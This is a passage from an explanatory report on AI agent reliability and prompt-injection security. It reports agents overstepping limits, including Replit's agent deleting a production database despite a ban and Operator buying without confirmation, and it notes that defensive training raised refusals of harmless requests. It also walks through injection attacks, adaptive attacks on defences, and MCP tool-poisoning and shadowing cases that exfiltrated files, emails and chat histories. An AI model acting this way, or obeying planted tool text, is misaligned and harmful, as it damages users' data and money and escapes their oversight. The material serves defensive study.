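Yao and colleagues read a sample of 36 failures in the shop. In 55% of them, the agent gave a tool a wrong input or gave the customer wrong or missing information. In another 25%, it made the wrong kind of decision. For example, one customer wanted to exchange two items, and the policy included a warning that the exchange tool works only once per order. The agent exchanged only the first item, so the second could no longer be exchanged. In the remaining 19%, the agent completed only part of a request,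 such as correcting an address in one order when the customer wanted it corrected in all of them.

The researchers also removed the policy from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's score in the shop fell only from 61% to 57%, which suggests that it had mostly been relying on common sense rather than the policy. At the airline, where common sense is little help with rules on things like baggage fees, the score fell from 33% to 11%.

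### What a test can miss

The way a test judges success affects which failures it can detect. τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one and counts any extra change to the records as a failure, so it detects many harmful side effects. But an agent that violates the policy by processing a return without first getting the customer's consent can still pass if the customer wanted the return.

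AppWorld, another test from 2024, also checks for unwanted changes. It resembles the dinner errand more closely because its agents work in a simulated world of personal apps. *ProST* (2025) describes nine apps, which the agents operate by writing code. They include versions of Gmail, Amazon, Spotify and the payment service Venmo, with data for about 100 fictitious people. The 750 tasks take an average of 9.8 calls each. Because the apps are simulated, no one loses money if an agent pays the wrong flatmate, and a tester can still detect the mistake.

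Fixed answers can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues report that a later review found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions. They used only the 26 tasks that passed the review. An agent can also find a solution that the test's designers missed. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes an example from Anthropic. A customer wanted to change a basic economy booking, which the airline's rules did not allow, so the test's expected answer was a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the cabin and then changed the flight, which the rules did allow. Low scores on the original airline tasks therefore partly reflect faults in the test.

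Tests on live services can miss unwanted actions. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 1,000 requests to answer using 36 real MCP servers. Nearly every request required at least two servers. No request named a tool, and on average each needed only about four of the 15 tools on offer. A language model graded each final answer against a list of facts and passed it if it covered at least 75% of them. An agent could therefore reach the answer by any route, but it could also alter a file or send a message along the way without lowering its grade.

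Meta's Muse Spark did best, with 82.2%. Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, lists a top score of 83.6% on its own page. In April 2026, Scale AI changed the grading model, added retries for temporary faults and replaced the 20-turn limit with a limit of 100 tool calls per task, so earlier scores are not comparable with later ones.

### Newer models fail later in the chain

Bandi and colleagues had software sort about 6,900 failures by their main cause. The most common cause was stopping too early, at 18.7%, followed by misunderstanding the task (15.1%) and combining the results wrongly (12.0%). Choosing the wrong tool accounted for 9.0%, misreading a result for 7.6% and badly formed inputs for 6.9%. In another 10.5% of failures, the agent called no tools. OpenAI's o3 Pro, a strong model in mathematics, did this in 40% of its failures, even though the tasks required looking things up.

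Overall, problems with the calls themselves caused 37% of the failures. The other 63% came from how the model interpreted the task and the results. Each failure gets only one label, assigned automatically, so small differences between the categories mean little.

GPT-5.4 failed 29% of the tasks. It stopped early in 41% of those failures, which is about 12% of all tasks. For GPT-5.5, that figure was about 1%, yet its overall score was at most five points higher, because in many cases it carried on to the end but still got the answer wrong. Misunderstood tasks, incorrectly combined results and logical errors all made up a larger share of its failures. Claude Opus 4.7 also rarely stopped early, and its most common problem was combining results incorrectly.

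This may both help and hurt users. A complete and confident answer based on a misread result is harder to catch than an assistant stopping halfway through the dinner errand.

Broken constraints made up only 1.7% of the failures in MCP-Atlas, perhaps because its tasks mostly involve finding facts and contain few rules to break. Rules cause far more trouble in benchmarks designed to test whether agents follow them. Surge AI's HANDBOOK.md benchmark gives agents long documents modelled on corporate policies, along with internal tools and outside MCP servers. The leading model on that benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 52.3%.

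### Scores in late 2026

Agents now get most parts of long professional tasks right but still often fail the task as a whole. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 tasks from 55 lines of work, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 77.4% when partial work earns credit, but it fully passes only 45.9% of the tasks. The gap is wider in a test of legal work by the company Harvey, where Agentpedia reports that Claude Fable 5 met 92% of the criteria on average but met all of them in only 16.9% of tasks. If the criteria were independent, about 21 per task would produce that gap.

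Fewer testers publish results for repeated tries, but the table below compares three tests that have them. CAR-bench is a benchmark for AI agents, and *EarthRecord* (2026) has agents answer questions about changes in land over four decades of satellite images. The last column shows the cube of the agent's average, which would be its result for three tries if every task were equally hard for it.

| Test | Agent | Right on one try, on average | Right on all three tries | All three, if tasks were equally hard |
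|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon, from Li and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6% | 20.4% | 5.8% |
| CAR-bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% | 30% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% | 31% |
| *EarthRecord* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 85.4% | 70% |
| *EarthRecord* | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.1% | 41.2% | 24% |
| *EarthRecord* | GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 18.6% | 6.6% |

In every row, the agent does far better over three tries than the last column would predict, so its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. The order of two agents can also change with the number of tries. GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on one try but five points behind on three.

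The satellite test, from November 2026, includes the newest models. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 193 of the 226 questions correctly every time, 20 incorrectly every time, and only 13 with mixed results, so the line between what it can and cannot do is fairly stable on this test. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had mixed results on 83 questions. Its average score is 27 points below that of Opus, but the gap grows to 44 points when only questions answered correctly in all three tries count. Someone who chooses a cheaper model based on its average score may therefore lose more reliability than they expect. However, the test only requires agents to answer questions, not to make correct changes to a calendar or mailbox.

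Rabanser and colleagues are more pessimistic. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks were the reviewed airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. Over those two years the models became much more accurate, but by the researchers' measure overall reliability improved only slightly, and on GAIA hardly at all. Results varied between runs even when the researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allow it. Small rounding differences, which can depend on how busy the server is, can still change a word early on, and that can lead the agent to take different steps.

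Part of this pessimism comes from how the researchers define consistency. Their score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs on a task. It equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. They want to measure reliability separately from ability, and an agent that always fails at the same things is at least predictable. But if a model used to fail a task five times out of five and now succeeds four times out of five, its consistency score falls from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer the new model. When agents go from always failing hard tasks to usually completing them, this score can stay flat or fall while pass^k rises.

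Some of their other findings do not depend on that formula. Many models that coped well with broken tools did worse when the researchers reworded the request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The order can matter, because an agent that emails dinner guests before booking a table may have to email them again.

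In the same study, newer models' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, they are not noticeably better at telling which of their own answers are wrong, and some recent models are worse. An assistant with that weakness cannot reliably tell its user which errands to double-check.

### A deleted database and an unwanted purchase

In July 2025, an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data behind a working product, despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues mention this case alongside one in which OpenAI's Operator bought something without getting the required confirmation from the user. In both cases, the agent dropped a constraint and caused a harmful side effect without an attacker's involvement.

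The ban was only text in the context of Replit's agent, which still had enough access to carry out the deletion. An assistant with read-only access that forgets a rule will usually produce a bad answer, but one with permission to delete or pay can destroy the user's database or lose their money.

Two incidents are not enough to estimate how often such things happen. In the airline tests, Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and that serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

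Most of the scores above, like the formula p^n, would count deleting a database as one failed task, the same as giving up at the first step. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure harm separately, multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity, and keep the result out of their overall reliability score. They argue that otherwise an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still get a good average. At 20 tasks a week, that agent would be expected to cause about ten catastrophes a year.

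## From 2024: training and filtering against injected instructions

Asking users to confirm actions doesn't stop a model from trying to follow planted instructions, so from 2024 AI companies and university researchers tried to train models to ignore them. They reasoned that models follow planted instructions because training taught them to follow instructions wherever they appear, and that more training could teach them which ones to ignore. If this worked, every connected app would become safer without its developer changing anything.

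### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared a language model to an operating system that gives every program, even a stranger's, full control of the machine. Real operating systems avoid this by giving programs different privileges. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, proposed ranking the text in the context in the same way:

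1. the system message, in which the developer sets the assistant's rules
2. the user's messages
3. the model's own earlier output
4. results from tools, such as web pages and emails

The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks. If the instruction conflicts with a higher one, the model should ignore it, or refuse the request if it cannot continue otherwise.

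To make training examples of compatible instructions, the team took a request for something like a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into parts, and put the parts at different ranks. They then trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. On examples of conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

For indirect prompt injection, the team used a blunter rule: they treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as a conflict. They had a second model insert instructions into search results and rewarded it whenever it misled the model under attack. They then trained their own model to give the original answer despite the inserted instructions.

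Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with the method and compared it with a copy trained without these examples. Resistance improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Simply describing the ranking in the system message worked much less well. General ability did not suffer, but the model refused more often in two tests that used harmless requests designed to resemble attacks.

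A ranking helps most when the planted text clearly contradicts the user. But if the user says, "Do what the landlord's email asks," they have given some authority to a tool result, and a model that ignores all instructions in tool results cannot do the task. Wallace and colleagues listed this blanket rule as something to refine, and expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

The method also relies on the software around the model to label each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more weight to anything with a privileged label, so the training helps an attacker who gets their text wrongly labelled as privileged.

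### Showing the model the wrong answer

*StruQ* (2024) separates instructions from data more strictly. Software in front of the model puts the developer's prompt and the outside data in separate fields, with reserved markers between them. It also removes those markers from the data so that an attacker cannot forge them. *StruQ* then trains the model to follow only the instructions in the developer's field.

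*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) argued that this training was incomplete because it showed the model only the right answer. A language model can produce an enormous number of texts, so making one more likely does little to make a particular bad one less likely.

SecAlign therefore trains on both wanted and unwanted answers. In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data describes the task, checking whether a number is prime. The data ends with a planted question about whether dinosaurs exist. The wanted answer is the function, and the unwanted answer is a reply about dinosaurs. The researchers built such examples by joining pairs of entries from a public dataset that already included an answer to each entry, so nobody had to write attacks or grade replies.

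Call the input with the planted text x, the wanted answer y_w and the unwanted answer y_l. StruQ minimises −log p(y_w | x), which only rewards the wanted answer. SecAlign uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation and minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a copy of the model frozen before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls when the wanted answer gains probability relative to the unwanted one. Comparing both with the frozen copy discourages the model from drifting so far that its writing becomes incoherent.

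The strongest attacks in the researchers' tests used software to search for effective text. Against Meta's Llama 3 8B, they succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. For a similar model from Mistral, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. SecAlign did not lower the general quality of the Llama model's answers.

However, the main test was narrow. An attack counted as successful only if the model began its answer with one particular word, and the model had no tools to misuse. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a retest of the released Llama models with more varied tasks and planted instructions. One of the same search methods scored above 0.80 against StruQ on two benchmarks and 0.72 against SecAlign on one of them, on a scale where 1 means every attack works.

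### Scanning what the tools return

A developer who cannot retrain the model can add a classifier, usually a much smaller model trained on examples of harmless text and known injections. The classifier checks each tool result before it reaches the assistant and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Google uses such classifiers in Gemini, along with other measures such as removing suspicious links and asking the user to confirm actions.

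The same sentence can be harmless in one email and an attack in another. "Please send Ana the guest list" is a normal request from Chloe, but it could be an attempt to steal the list if a stranger wrote it and the address given for Ana belongs to someone else. A classifier given only the email cannot distinguish the two cases, so any test of a classifier has to measure both the attacks it stops and the legitimate tasks it disrupts.

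### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that does this. An agent makes tool calls in four simulated sets of apps filled with invented data. Each set has ordinary user tasks and attacker's goals, and the researchers pair every task with every goal in the same set.

| Apps | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs | A user task | An attacker's goal |
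|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | Count today's appointments | Send out a security code |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | Invite a colleague whose address is on her website | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
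| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | Pay a bill | Send the attacker as much money as possible |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 | | |

In each of the 629 pairs, the planted text is in a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and where the agent will come across it while doing the user's task. Some tasks take as many as 18 calls. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the agent's answer and the state of the apps to see whether the user's task is done and whether the attacker got what they wanted. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

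AgentDojo reports three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of pairs of user task and injected task in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those pairs in which the attacker's goal is met. All three are necessary because an agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score.

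In 2024, no model tested completed more than about two thirds of the tasks even without an attack, and most lost another 10 to 25 percentage points under attack. The best single attack against GPT-4o succeeded in 47.7% of the pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. In the Slack apps, where attackers controlled much of what the tools returned, it succeeded 92% of the time. But it never fully achieved one goal in the travel apps, which required both booking a hotel and emailing the user's personal details. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too.

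The researchers then added defences to GPT-4o. A classifier cut the attack success rate to about 8%, but each alarm ended the task, and there were so many false alarms that utility fell significantly. Repeating the user's request after every tool call was a reasonable defence against this attack, though the researchers doubted it would work against an attack designed to get around it. Having the model pick the tools it needed before it read any outside text cut the rate to 7.5%.

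Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack. They wanted others to keep adding new attacks to AgentDojo, including ones tailored to each defence. However, developers kept testing their defences against fixed sets of known attacks, and many reported attack success rates near zero.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who could adapt their attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two to stop users from getting harmful material out of a model.

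Their automated attacks ran in a loop. A program proposed some text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write better text. The team used three versions of this loop, one based on reinforcement learning, one on evolutionary search and one on the model's gradients. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
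|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to show the model which parts to trust | Above 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Success in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the right answer to the injected one | 96% |
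| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from doing a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

AgentDojo's stock attacks had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Attacks designed to beat Meta SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time.

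Nasr and colleagues explain why fixed tests overstate how well defences work. Developers often train or tune a defence on known attacks and then test it on similar ones. In most uses of machine learning, doing well on familiar cases still has some value, but an attacker can look for an unfamiliar case and use only that one. The text that got past the classifiers often looked like routine office business, and a classifier strict enough to catch it would also have blocked a lot of real mail.

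On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search for attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

The study does not show how hard the defences are to break in practice. The researchers deliberately gave attackers plenty of computing power, and in the classifier tests the attacker could see the classifier's suspicion score for each attempt. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually gets no such feedback. The researchers still thought classifiers were worth having, because they are easy to add and stop simple attacks.

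Google had reached a similar conclusion about Gemini in May 2025. Its security researchers found that standard defences worked well against basic attacks but less well against adaptive ones, according to SecurityBrief. Google DeepMind (2025) therefore trained Gemini on injections from its own automated attacker. It says this lowered the attack success rate without much effect on normal tasks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a set of adaptive attacks that Google runs continuously against each version of the model.

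### Newer models against software and people

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used GPT-5 to write and refine attacks for 80 pairs of tasks and goals from AgentDojo. The best method succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, and 4.7% of the time against GPT-5 itself.

That average does not show how many tasks were vulnerable. The researchers repeated the whole process four times and tested each resulting attack six times. In 30% of the pairs, at least one attempt against GPT-5 succeeded.

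The attacks' success depended heavily on the quality of the model that wrote them. In the version where one text had to work for many tasks, success against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4% when the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks. Attackers therefore get better tools as models improve. But the text that GPT-5 wrote to attack itself failed completely in the travel apps, which the researchers had left out when they refined it. Text refined on Qwen3-4B with a different method almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

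Most of the evidence from human attackers comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. In most scenarios the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply, which is often all a user reads.

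Every model failed some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents with connected tools (4.8%) than against coding agents (2.5%). Unlike in the 2024 AgentDojo results, more capable models were not generally easier to attack, and within the Claude family the most capable model was the hardest to attack. Attack success seemed to depend more on which company trained the model than on how capable the model was.

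Participants could see the conversation their text would enter and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so a single message from a real attacker would probably succeed less often. But successful attacks continued at a steady rate throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

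### From one try to a hundred

An attacker needs to succeed only once. If each try works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, the chance is about 10% after ten tries and 63% after a hundred. This is pass@k for the attacker. The user needs every try to succeed, which is pass^k, so more tries raise the attacker's chance of success and lower the user's.

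AI companies' figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the attacker had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, counted per query, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI had trained GPT-Red through self-play. Training against GPT-Red is closer to the adaptive training that Nasr and colleagues recommend than to training on a fixed list of attacks. But the evaluation also uses GPT-Red, so it shows less about attackers who use other methods.

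Anthropic's figures for successful injection attacks vary widely with the task. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments, without Anthropic's additional safeguards. For coding tests that allowed 200 attempts per scenario, Digital Applied (2026) gives rates of 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for the newer Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

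Google's launch material for Gemini 3 said that resistance to injected instructions had improved but gave no figure, as VentureBeat notes. Dziemian and colleagues provide some outside evidence of improvement. They reran 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one model in the competition, and 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

The table below applies the formula to some of these rates. The tests differ too much for it to rank the models.

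| Model and test | Success per try | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's indirect test | 0.21% | 2% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, public competition | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect test | 3.77% | 32% | 98% |
| GPT-5, from Hofer and colleagues | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser, before safeguards | 31.5% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

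Real attempts are not independent, and some tasks are much safer than others, so the formula often overstates the danger to any one task. In the study by Hofer and colleagues, 24 independent attempts, each with a 4.7% chance of success, would have broken nearly 70% of the pairs, but the actual figure was 30%. In the competition, people made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of more than 300 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, but they broke 13.

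Even so, a few more tries can make an attack much more likely to succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with 1.8 million attempts. With a selected set of the attacks, one query made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of test cases, and ten queries raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models.

An attacker can target an assistant connected to mail with a single email. They can also send a hundred different emails to one person, or the same email to a hundred people, and need an assistant to act on only one of them.

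### Can training solve the problem?

In a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned the same month that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection can be, because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. It advised making attacks less likely and limiting the damage when one succeeds.

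The usual reply is that an incomplete defence can still be worth having. Google argues that its layers force attackers to use methods that are easier to detect or that cost more. Attacks refined on Qwen3-4B failed, which supports this argument, at least for that method. An attacker who cannot practise on a free model has to practise on the real one, where the company that runs it may notice. The drop in the success rate from 3.77% to 0.21% per try also means that an attacker needs about 18 times as many tries for each success.

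How much that helps depends on how easily an attacker can keep trying and how much a success is worth. A spammer can easily send eighteen times as many emails, but someone who wants one particular executive's files may not be able to send hundreds of odd messages without being noticed. Better attacking models also reduce the effort required. Hofer and colleagues needed only about 0.6 hours per run to refine an attack on a single task, using a model that companies have since surpassed.

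## From late 2024: a shared protocol for tools, and attacks through the tools themselves

Training and filters mostly guard against text that a tool returns, such as a stranger's email, and offer less protection against a tool whose maker is dishonest. This gap mattered more after Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, because a tool built to that standard could work with many companies' assistants.

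Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) says the problem was that every new data source needed its own custom implementation. For example, a plugin written for ChatGPT did not connect the same app to Claude. Without a standard, connecting M assistants to N apps takes M × N integrations. With a shared protocol, each assistant and each app needs only one implementation, for a total of M + N. For ten assistants and a thousand apps, that means 1,010 implementations instead of 10,000 integrations. A shared protocol also helps attackers, because a hostile tool written once can reach the users of all ten assistants.

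### From the tool list to the result

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The host is the assistant's own application, such as ChatGPT or Claude. A server is a program that offers an app's tools, either over the internet or on the user's own computer. A client is a component that talks to a single server, and the host runs one for each server.

Take call 5 of the dinner errand, in which the assistant moves the reservation to Saturday. If the booking service ran an MCP server, the exchange could go like this:

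1. The client contacts the booking server. If the server requires a login, it refuses and points the client to an authorisation server. The host opens a browser page, the user logs in and agrees, and the client receives an access token, which it attaches to every later request.
2. The client asks for the list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a formal specification of the inputs.
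3. The host puts these descriptions into the context, beside those from the calendar and mail servers. The model reads them all and chooses the tool for moving a reservation.
4. The client sends the server the tool's name and the inputs, here the new date and time.
5. The server makes the change and returns a result, which the host adds to the context. If the server first needs something from the user, such as agreement to a fee, it returns a question instead, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

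Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the login in step 1 optional, and servers on the user's own computer normally take their credentials from settings on that computer.

Clients and servers used to keep a session open between these steps. The July 2026 version of the protocol removed sessions, so each request now carries its own details (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to keep information between calls, such as a half-finished booking, gives the model a reference to include in the next one. The maintainers found that this worked better than hidden session data, though it gives the model one more input to copy correctly.

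One of MCP's design principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host enforces this by giving each server only what it needs. But the host merges every server's tool descriptions and results into a single context for the model, so a server that cannot read the user's mail can still supply text that the model reads just before using the mail tool.

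According to its specification, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) cannot enforce its own security principles and leaves that job to the companies that build hosts. These companies are supposed to get the user's consent before any tool runs, and not to rely on a server's description of its tools' behaviour unless they trust the server. The November 2025 version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) also recommended, but did not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

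### MCP in late 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT* presents the development kit for ChatGPT's MCP-based apps as an open standard too. The kit adds a way to design the interface users see in the chat. OpenAI has since gone back to calling these apps "plugins". Its *Plugin guidelines* apply to everything in the ChatGPT directory, where a plugin can now contain MCP servers, skills (written instructions for a kind of task) or both.

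Anthropic calls the MCP servers that people add to Claude "connectors". *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's directory had over 950 servers, which millions of people used every day. In December 2025, MCP moved to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, so Anthropic no longer owns it alone.

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's development kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but there is little doubt that MCP has become the usual way to connect an assistant to an app.

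The success of the Model Context Protocol has caused a reliability problem. In their August 2026 roadmap, its maintainers noted that a server with a hundred tools fills the context before the user has asked anything, and that models tend to make worse choices from longer lists. They plan to let servers show a few tools at first and reveal more as the conversation becomes more specific. That should help the model, but users could approve a server before they or their assistant have seen most of its tools.

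### Instructions in a tool's description

A server's author writes the descriptions of its tools. The model reads them in full, while the user usually sees only a name or a short summary. Hiding malicious instructions in these descriptions is called tool poisoning, a term from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on April 1, 2025.

Invariant tested the attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, using a server whose only tool added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer and put their contents in an extra input. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the files, which held login keys and credentials for other servers, and sent their contents to the attacker's server in an ordinary tool call. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog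 did not show the full input.

In a second test, Invariant connected a trusted server for sending email. The description of the adding tool contained false information about how to use the email tool. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant calls this shadowing. The agent did not need to call the adding tool, so a user who checked the log would have seen only calls to the trusted mail server.

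The AMZPRO plugin had affected ChatGPT in the same way in 2023, but Invariant showed that an attacker could use this weakness to redirect someone's email.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 7, 2025) described an attack that combined shadowing with a change after approval. The user's agent was connected to whatsapp-mcp, a trusted server that could list chats and send messages, and to the attacker's server, which offered one tool that returned a random fact. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it.

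On its second launch, the attacker's server replaced the description of its random-facts tool with instructions about WhatsApp. Some clients showed users a tool's description at first but did not announce later changes. The agent had already listed the user's chats, so the chat history was in its context when the user next asked it to send a message. The model followed the planted instructions, replaced the recipient's number with the attacker's and copied the history into the message, which WhatsApp delivered.

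The agent read the chat history from WhatsApp and sent it out through WhatsApp, using the permissions the user had given it, so the history never passed through the attacker's server. Encryption did not help, because it protects a message from everyone except its recipient, and the recipient was the attacker. Running the attacker's server in a sandbox would not have helped either, because the server only supplied a list of tools.

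The agent asked the user to confirm the message, but the dialog showed only the beginning of the text and a phone number with no name, which is hard to check for anyone who relies on a contact list.

Two days later Invariant added a version of the attack that needed no hostile server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, and the planted text reached the model when the agent listed the chats. This version leaked the user's contacts but was somewhat harder to carry out. Invariant suggested that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, perhaps because of training such as OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. If so, that training protects users better against instructions in tool results, such as a stranger's email, than against instructions in the description of a tool they have installed.

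Invariant, which sells products that guard against such attacks, tested both versions in Cursor but did not report how often they worked. But another security company, Trail of Bits, soon found a further use for the same weakness. Its *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a poisoned description that has no effect until the user types a certain common phrase. The model then forwards the whole conversation so far. MCP's design keeps servers from reading the conversation, but it cannot stop the model from sending it to them.

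### Malicious packages and skills

The first widely reported attack outside a laboratory came through postmark-mcp, a package that let an assistant send mail through Postmark, an email service for businesses. The package was on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and its publisher had no connection with Postmark. In September 2025 Koi Security reported that the first 15 versions had worked as promised and that the next one secretly copied every outgoing email to the publisher.

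In this case, the model correctly called a suitable tool, and the tool's code leaked the emails. Nothing had misled the model, so even complete immunity to prompt injection would not have prevented the leak.

Skills have also carried malware. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, became popular in early 2026, and its users can extend it with skills from a public registry called ClawHub. Koi Security checked 2,857 of these skills in February 2026 and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. Most of the malicious skills included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was actually a program for stealing data.

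A model is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so training it to ignore instructions from outsiders offers little protection once the user has installed a bad skill. Skills are spreading beyond OpenClaw. OpenAI accepts them in its directory, and in October 2026 MCP's maintainers released a beta version of skills delivered over the protocol.

MCP-SafetyBench, a benchmark from late 2025, tests models against such attacks using real MCP servers. Its tasks take several turns and cover web search, browser automation, navigation, financial analysis and code repositories. The 20 kinds of attack it includes can come from the server, the host or the user. Models varied widely in their resistance and became more vulnerable as tasks grew longer and involved more servers. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) cites the benchmark as evidence that work across several servers and turns carries risks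 that isolated tests of prompt injection miss. AgentDojo, for example, plants its attacks in the output of legitimate tools, so a low attack success rate there shows little about how a model would treat a poisoned tool description.

### Connectors that change after approval

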